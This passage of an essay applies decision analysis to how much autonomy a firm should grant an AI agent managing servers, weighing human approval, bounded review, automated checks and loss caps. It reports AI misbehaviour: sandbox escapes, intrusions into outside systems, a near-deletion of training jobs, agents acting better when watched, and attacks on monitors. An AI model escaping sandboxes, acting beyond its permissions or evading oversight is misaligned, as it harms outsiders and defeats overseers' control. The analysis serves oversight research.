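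This makes a good case for partial delegation such as BOUNDED. It is less clear that the theorem about delegating everything counts against FULL, because an agent that only runs servers will never face most of the decisions on which it and the firm might disagree. Its alignment only has to be good enough for the decisions it will face.

To calculate an expected result, the firm needs probabilities for what the agent believes and values and for the decisions it will face. Without them, the firm can't use this method to decide whether to delegate. It could still work out a break-even point. If some of Bob's boxes lose Alice 100, she should stop delegating to him once these make up more than about 1 in 83. But the firm would have to judge whether its own agent was above or below that kind of threshold. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning this by trial and error when tasks recur and the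 stakes are low, and point out that this works less well as the stakes rise.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, sets out a policy for an organisation that has one recommendation from an AI and another from an established process it has already checked. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the two and revises the weight as evidence comes in. For example, if an investment firm's AI recommends holding 80 per cent in shares and its usual model recommends 40 per cent, giving the AI a weight of a quarter means holding 50 per cent.

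The weight depends on beliefs about a hidden state, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. The organisation updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule:

$$b(i)=\frac{q(i)\,\Pi(i)}{\sum_j q(j)\,\Pi(j)}$$

Here Π(*i*) is the probability of state *i* before the new evidence, *q*(*i*) measures how strongly the evidence supports that state, and *b*(*i*) is the updated probability. The policy then chooses the weight that best balances expected gains against several penalties over the long run. One of these penalizes relying on the AI when beliefs are uncertain or unstable and the possible losses are large.

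Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The table gives average annual growth in per cent.

| Simulated AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3 | −2.5 | 5.6 |
| Improving | 4.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Perfect | 4.7 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

The policy protected well against the fragile AI. The largest fall in the investment's value averaged 12.5 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the AI alone. However, the policy captured only about a third of the extra growth that a perfect AI would have produced.

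Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules in four settings, and it scored best in all but the one where the AI was persistently poor. This is not surprising, because the score penalised risky delegation much as the policy does. On investment performance alone, the policy tied in average rank with a rule based on the AI's reported confidence.

In a replay of historical market data, as Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's weight from 26 to 76 per cent, as intended. But the return relative to its volatility fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon does not offer the replay as proof of a good investment strategy, but it shows that a policy can respond correctly to its own measure of evidence and still produce worse results.

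The policy needs a list of hidden states, a starting probability for each, the chance of moving from one to another, and the loss in each. Suppose the server firm used it with its three scenarios and saw a warning that was 20 times as likely in HIDDEN FAULT as in either of the other two. The optimistic engineer's probability for HIDDEN FAULT would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the pessimistic engineer's from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. Both would choose BOUNDED. After a second, independent warning of the same strength, their probabilities would be 67 and 80 per cent, and both would choose APPROVAL. So the starting probabilities matter much less once the firm has seen clear warnings.

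They matter a great deal if the first clear warning is the disaster itself. If the firm gives HIDDEN FAULT a probability of zero and assumes that the agent can't develop such a fault later, no evidence will raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero. Leaving the scenario off the list has the same effect. In Dixon's design, the AI also supplies some of the evidence, so a firm worried about misalignment would need evidence from elsewhere, such as its reviewers' records.

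Another weakness of "Belief-at-Risk", Dixon's measure of the risk in delegating, is that it can fall as a firm becomes more certain that an agent is faulty. The measure multiplies the uncertainty of the firm's beliefs by the expected loss and by one plus the rate at which those beliefs are changing. Suppose a hidden fault would cause a loss of 100, a sound agent would cause none, and beliefs are steady. If the firm thinks the two are equally likely, the measure is about 32. If it becomes 99 per cent sure of the fault, the measure falls to about 5, because little uncertainty is left. The policy's other terms, such as expected gains and ordinary risk, would still count against the agent, but the firm should not use this measure alone as an alarm.

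Two recommendations about a server would also be hard to average. If the agent recommends deleting a database and the usual process would keep it, a weight of a quarter does not produce a safe compromise.

### Act, escalate or abort

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a rule better suited to such all-or-nothing actions. Before the agent acts, a separate system simulates many possible futures. It estimates the average loss in the worst few per cent of those futures and the probability that the agent's plan will break a fixed constraint. The organisation sets a limit on each, and a plan is admissible only if it stays within both.

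- The agent acts if its plan is admissible and has the highest expected result among the admissible plans.
- It escalates, which means asking a person, if its plan is inadmissible but escalating is admissible.
- Otherwise it aborts.

This is more flexible than BOUNDED, because it judges each plan by its estimated risk instead of sorting actions in advance.

Duffey illustrates the limits with two plans that run for 20 steps. At each step there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn bad for the rest of the run. In normal conditions, the aggressive plan earns 1.2 a step and the conservative plan 1.0. In bad conditions, both lose 2 a step, and the aggressive plan also loses 10 when conditions change. A total of −40 or worse breaks the constraint.

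In 200,000 simulated runs, the aggressive plan had an average result of 8.75 and the conservative plan 8.87. But the aggressive plan broke the constraint in 7.8 per cent of runs, compared with 2.0 per cent for the conservative plan, which shows that plans with similar averages can differ in how often they fail severely.

The violation rates follow almost entirely from the assumed 2 per cent chance, at each step, that conditions turn bad. The conservative plan breaks the constraint only if they turn bad at the first step, which has a 2 per cent chance. The aggressive plan breaks it if they turn bad in any of the first four steps, which has a 7.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>). If the organisation allows violations in up to 5 per cent of runs, and its limit on average losses in the worst futures is ignored, the aggressive plan is inadmissible. If the chance were 1 per cent a step, the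 aggressive plan would break the constraint in only 3.9 per cent of runs and have the better average result, so the rule would select it.

Running more simulations would not show which figure is right. Duffey ran enough to get a narrow 95 per cent range for the aggressive plan's violation rate, from 7.70 to 7.92 per cent. That range measures only the error from running a limited number of simulations, so it would have been just as narrow if the assumed 2 per cent were badly wrong. Duffey accepts that all the results depend on the simulator, and says that when it is poorly calibrated they are only "bounds under stated assumptions".

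Without a probability for bad conditions, the organisation can't tell whether the aggressive plan is admissible. It could instead find the probability at which the answer changes, about 1.3 per cent a step in this example, or require the agent to escalate whenever nobody can defend an estimate. Duffey's method lets the organisation apply its limits to cautious estimates instead of best guesses. If the server firm used the upper limit on the failure rate from real test runs and allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure, the agent could act alone only after about 300 runs without a failure, so a lack of data would lead to more human review.

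That default is only as safe as the review. In Duffey's simple model of an agent, escalating or aborting has a fixed cost and removes the risk that acting alone would cause a catastrophe. Elsewhere Duffey argues that organisations should test human oversight instead of assuming it works, and says that simulated interventions reduced severe losses but did not eliminate them. At the server firm, tired reviewers and delayed security fixes would be dangers under this default, as they are under APPROVAL.

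## A robust analysis of one AI agent's autonomy

RAND developed RDM for decisions much like the server firm's, but hardly anyone has applied it to AI. A 2023 proposal was to simulate governments, AI companies and users as separate agents, then search tens of thousands of scenarios for rules that perform acceptably in most of them. It outlined two applications, to fairness between demographic groups and to the risk that AI poses to human survival. In 2026 another advocate of the method had still seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance, despite many forecasts and strategic scenarios. They suggested building a model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans, for instance against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Any mistakes in a shared model, however, would affect every think tank that used it.

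There seems to be no published RDM analysis of how much autonomy to give an AI agent, though two recent papers come close. Mengesha cites research on RDM, but a panel would write the scenarios for the proposed registry. Dixon also relies on simulation, but the paper's delegation rule needs starting probabilities.

The server firm's choice is simple enough to work through by hand. The analysis is an illustration, and its payoffs are invented.

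### From three scenarios to a range of failure rates

A range of failure rates now replaces the three scenarios. The firm keeps the benefits it would get from a sound agent, which are 2, 8 and 10 million dollars a year under APPROVAL, BOUNDED and FULL. It also considers OFF, which means not deploying the agent and is worth 0. The agent takes 1 million actions a year, and each severe failure costs 50 million dollars. Three quantities are uncertain:

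- *r* is the failure rate, the chance that an action would cause a severe failure if nobody stopped it.
- *c* is the share of these bad actions that reviewers catch when they see them.
- *s* is the share of bad actions that the firm has classed as irreversible, and that reviewers therefore see under BOUNDED.

Without any review, the agent's expected losses are *D* = 50,000,000 × *r* million dollars a year.

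| Policy | Expected result (millions of dollars a year) |
|---|---|
| OFF | 0 |
| APPROVAL | 2 − *D*(1 − *c*) |
| BOUNDED | 8 − *D*(1 − *sc*) |
| FULL | 10 − *D* |

Suppose *c* is 0.8, *s* is 0.9 and the agent attempts one bad action in 10 million, so that *D* is 5. Under BOUNDED, reviewers see 90 of every 100 bad actions and stop 72. The other 28 get through, which costs an average of 1.4 million dollars a year and leaves 6.6 million. APPROVAL lets only 20 through but earns much less before losses, so it nets 1 million. FULL nets 5 million.

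The firm tries failure rates from one in a billion to one in 10,000 and calculates each policy's regret at each rate, in millions of dollars a year. It doesn't say how likely any of the rates is.

| Failure rate per action | OFF | APPROVAL | BOUNDED | FULL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in a billion | 9.95 | 7.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.50 | 7.60 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.60 | 5.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
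| 1 in a million | 0 | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 98 | 132 | 490 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 998 | 1,392 | 4,990 |

FULL is the best policy below a rate of about 5.6 in 100 million. BOUNDED is best from there up to about 5.7 in 10 million, and above that the firm should not deploy the agent. APPROVAL is never best, because reviewers miss a fifth of the bad actions. It beats BOUNDED above 1.5 in a million, but both lose money at those rates.

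If the firm calls any regret above 2 million dollars a failure, each policy fails under these conditions:

- FULL fails above 1.1 in 10 million.
- BOUNDED fails above 7.1 in 10 million.
- OFF fails below 4.3 in 10 million.
- APPROVAL fails at every rate.

With *c* and *s* fixed, only one quantity varies, so the firm can find these conditions without a scenario-discovery algorithm. The conditions also don't depend on how the firm spaces the rates.

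The policy that minimax regret selects depends on the highest failure rate considered. Over the whole grid, it selects OFF, whose largest regret is under 10 million. If the firm could rule out every rate above about 1.3 in a million, minimax regret would select BOUNDED. By the 3/*n* bound, ruling out those rates would take about 2.3 million actions without a severe failure. Showing that the rate is low enough for FULL to be the best policy would take about 54 million such actions, or 54 years of the agent's work.

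The largest regrets in the table are unrealistic. At a rate of one in 10,000, the agent would attempt 100 disasters a year, and the firm would surely switch it off after the first one got through. That would limit the regret of any policy that uses the agent to about 50 million, but OFF would still have the smallest regret.

These results are averages, so they don't show the chance of a ruinous loss in a single year. Near the top of BOUNDED's range, there is about a 15 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs 50 million dollars. Suppose such a loss would bankrupt the firm and its directors will accept only a 1 per cent chance of it. FULL is then acceptable up to a rate of 1 in 100 million, BOUNDED up to 3.6 in 100 million and APPROVAL up to 5 in 100 million. Between 3.6 and 5, APPROVAL is the only acceptable way to use the agent. A firm that fears bankruptcy can therefore have reason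 to require approval for every action even when its reviewers miss a fifth of the bad ones, but only within this narrow range of rates.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

A catch rate of 80 per cent may be far too optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers took part in a coding study with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests on the tester's screen. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

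An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The table below shows how the catch rate changes the firm's choice if *s* stays at 0.9. It gives the highest number of failures per 10 million actions at which each policy is best.

| Reviewers catch | FULL | BOUNDED | APPROVAL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.6% | 2.0 | never best | never best |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.9 | never best |
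| 80% | 0.6 | 5.7 | never best |
| 99% | 0.4 | 12 | 40 |

If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, human review is never worth its cost. In that case, the firm should choose FULL if the agent fails less than twice in 10 million actions and should otherwise not use it. BOUNDED is not the best option at any failure rate unless reviewers catch at least 22 per cent of bad actions, and APPROVAL is not unless they catch about 97 per cent. If they catch 99 per cent, APPROVAL is best when the agent fails between about 1.2 and 4 times in a million actions.

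There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure directly to the server firm. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and they reviewed commands as a side task while coding. Trained reviewers who look after their own firm's servers should do better. Anthropic, which makes the agent, also had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe.

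Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action, at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose which mode to use, so the sessions may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

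The number of requests probably matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses software, and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. (This is a share of all actions, so it is not an estimate of *s*, which is a share of bad ones.) If the firm's agent were similar, reviewers would see about 8,000 requests a year under BOUNDED and 1 million under APPROVAL. At five minutes each, BOUNDED would need one reviewer and APPROVAL nearly 50 people.

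So the firm should not assume the same catch rate for both policies. Reviewers under APPROVAL see over a hundred times as many requests as reviewers under BOUNDED, who have time to think. If the BOUNDED reviewers catch 80 per cent, the APPROVAL reviewers have to catch at least 72 per cent to stop as many bad actions. Below 72 per cent, BOUNDED is better at every failure rate.

People may also review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the firm could reasonably try having its reviewers consider a whole sequence of changes at once.

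### How much autonomy agents already have

Many people who could approve every action choose not to. In Anthropic's study of agent use from late 2025 to early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so some of them had switched from approving actions to watching for problems.

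Across Anthropic's wider customer base, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard. People appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest. These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying, it had no information about safeguards outside the records, and the data covered only one company's models.

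Even users who formally kept manual approval had often weakened it. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A firm that adopts APPROVAL could drift into FULL in the same way, while its directors still believe a person checks everything.

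In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Customers can still choose manual approval, but most people usually keep the default.

The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, an exception that applies directly to the server firm. One incident inside Anthropic shows why such changes need some kind of check. Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

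### What the firm can measure or change

A policy that earns *B* million dollars a year with a sound agent breaks even at a failure rate of

$$r^* = \frac{B}{N L m}$$

where *N* is the number of actions a year, *L* is the cost of a failure in millions and *m* is the share of bad actions that get through. For BOUNDED, this is 8/(1,000,000 × 50 × 0.28), or 5.7 in 10 million. The firm may never learn whether its agent's true rate is above or below *r*\*, but it can measure or change everything on the right-hand side.

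The catch rate is much easier to measure than the failure rate. The firm needs 54 million clean runs to justify FULL, but it could estimate the catch rate by slipping 400 fake dangerous requests into the reviewers' queue over a year, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers caught 320, the 95 per cent range for *c* would be about 76 to 84 per cent, and BOUNDED's break-even rate would lie between 5.1 and 6.6 in 10 million.

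To estimate *s*, the firm could ask people who did not write the list of irreversible actions to think of ways the agent could do lasting damage, then count how many of these would go to a reviewer under the list. It could then extend the list. If reviewers saw every bad action and still caught 80 per cent, BOUNDED would break even at 8 in 10 million instead of 5.7 in 10 million.

Limiting the cost of a failure helps more. The firm could keep backups that the agent cannot reach, hold deleted files for a month before erasing them, or restrict how many machines the agent can change in an hour. If these measures reduced the cost from 50 million dollars to 5 million, every threshold would rise tenfold. FULL would be best up to a failure rate of 5.6 in 10 million, BOUNDED up to 5.7 in a million, and the number of clean runs needed to justify FULL would fall to 5.4 million. The measures have to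 work during a failure, so the firm should test them by trying to restore its systems from the backups.

RDM also involves looking for new policies, and the firm can base one on the experiment with testers. Under this policy, SCREENED, an automated check blocks dangerous actions and the rest go ahead without human approval. Suppose SCREENED earns 9.5 million dollars with a sound agent and the check catches 89 per cent of bad actions. SCREENED is then better than BOUNDED at every failure rate, and better than FULL at failure rates above 1.1 in 100 million. It breaks even at a failure rate of 1.7 in a million.

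But the 89 per cent comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. If the check caught only half of the agent's real mistakes, BOUNDED would do better above about 1.4 in 10 million. Tests by outsiders give mixed evidence. Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples, and the check still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic improved it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the latest Claude models through malicious text succeeded. Those attempts were 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, so if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit on the success rate is nearer 4 per cent than 0.4 per cent.

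Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped little in the experiment. The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused only 6 of them. At their usual rate they would have refused about 16, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. A firm that pays for both should test whether its reviewers catch what the check misses.

### When copies fail together

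The model treats each action as a separate gamble, but the firm might run 100 copies of the same agent, all with the same faults. An unusual date or a corrupted update could make them all fail at once.

At a rate of one in 10 million, copies that fail independently would cause about one severe failure every ten years, each costing $50 million. If the copies always failed together, the firm would face 100 failures at once every thousand years, costing $5 billion in total. Expected losses are the same in both cases, so the thresholds don't change. But few firms could survive losing $5 billion at once, and the loss could be larger if the firm was relying on healthy servers to restore the damaged ones.

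Shared faults also weaken the evidence from testing. If 100 copies always succeed or fail together, 54 million clean runs contain only 540,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5.6 in 100 million to 5.6 in a million. At the higher rate, the firm should not deploy the agent at all. The firm can reduce this danger by installing updates on a few servers at a time and by running agents from different developers, provided those agents don't have the same weaknesses.

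### Harm to outsiders

The 50 million dollars covers only the firm's own losses. Suppose each failure also costs the firm's customers and other people 450 million. If we count everyone's losses, FULL is best only up to a failure probability of 5.6 in a billion, and BOUNDED only up to 5.7 in 100 million. At one in 10 million, BOUNDED earns the firm 6.6 million dollars a year but leaves society as a whole 6 million worse off. No decision method will correct this if the firm leaves other people's losses out of the table, though legal liability could give it a reason to include them.

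AI agents have already harmed outsiders, as when Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each intrusion harmed an organisation other than the developer that had chosen how to run the test.

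### How far to trust an invented model

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If BOUNDED earned 9 million dollars with a sound agent instead of 8, the rate below which FULL is best would fall by half, to 2.8 in 100 million. A real firm would have to replace these invented figures with its own and vary them along with the failure rate. Whatever the figures, halving either the cost of a failure or the share of bad actions that get through doubles the rate at which a policy breaks even.

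A more serious weakness is that *c* and *s* may be lowest for the failures that matter most. Fake requests measure how well reviewers catch dangers that somebody thought to fake. In HIDDEN FAULT, *s* might be 0.3 instead of 0.9. BOUNDED would then be best only between 1.7 and 2.1 in 10 million, and it would never be best if *s* were below 0.25. The firm can't measure this *s* by checking its list against known dangers. A cap on losses is more dependable here because it can work even when nobody recognises the harmful action in advance.

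The model also assumes that the agent attempts bad actions at the same rate under every policy. An agent that behaves better when it expects a person to check its actions would have a lower rate under APPROVAL than under FULL, so a record collected under APPROVAL would make FULL look safer than it is. The number of actions could also change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times faster. If the firm's agent took 2.5 times as many actions for the same benefit, every threshold would fall by 60 per cent.

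### How developers justify a release

AI developers face a larger version of the firm's decision when they release a model, and they usually state their conclusions in words. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low at its release in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to confine a program), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but there is no formula for converting the 3.1 per cent into a rating of "low".

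Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It makes eight main claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In outline, the argument multiplies the probability of a kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and the probability that the safeguards fail. These correspond roughly to *r*, the cost of a failure and 1 − *c*, respectively, in the firm's model.

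The claim about covert capabilities supports much of the rest of the argument. If models can't hide bad behaviour, then failing to find any is good evidence that there is little to find. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that they recognise tests more often than it believes. Either one would weaken several claims at once, as a shared fault can disable two safeguards.

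In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty. Raising the rating was a sensible response to the incidents, but readers cannot tell how much Anthropic's estimate moved. In the firm's model, "low" could describe one failure in a billion actions, where FULL is best, or one in a million, where the firm should not use the agent.

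Outside review has been limited. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check the reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future.

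The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, and thinks Anthropic's process usually produces good decisions. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he describes such ratings as "a function of vibes" (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also asks what biology test result would have been high enough to change the decision.

A developer could publish the conditions that would have changed its decision, as the firm can for each of its policies. It might state how often its monitoring would have to miss bad behaviour, or how much damage a single failure would have to do, before it withheld the model. Outsiders could then test the monitoring and argue about the damage without first agreeing on how likely the model is to be misaligned. Replacing "low" with a percentage would not necessarily help, since the percentage could be just as much of a guess.

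Anthropic already varies access in a way that resembles the firm's choice of autonomy level. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos. Fable's safeguards mainly address misuse by people, so they would do less to stop the model from causing harm while carrying out an ordinary request.
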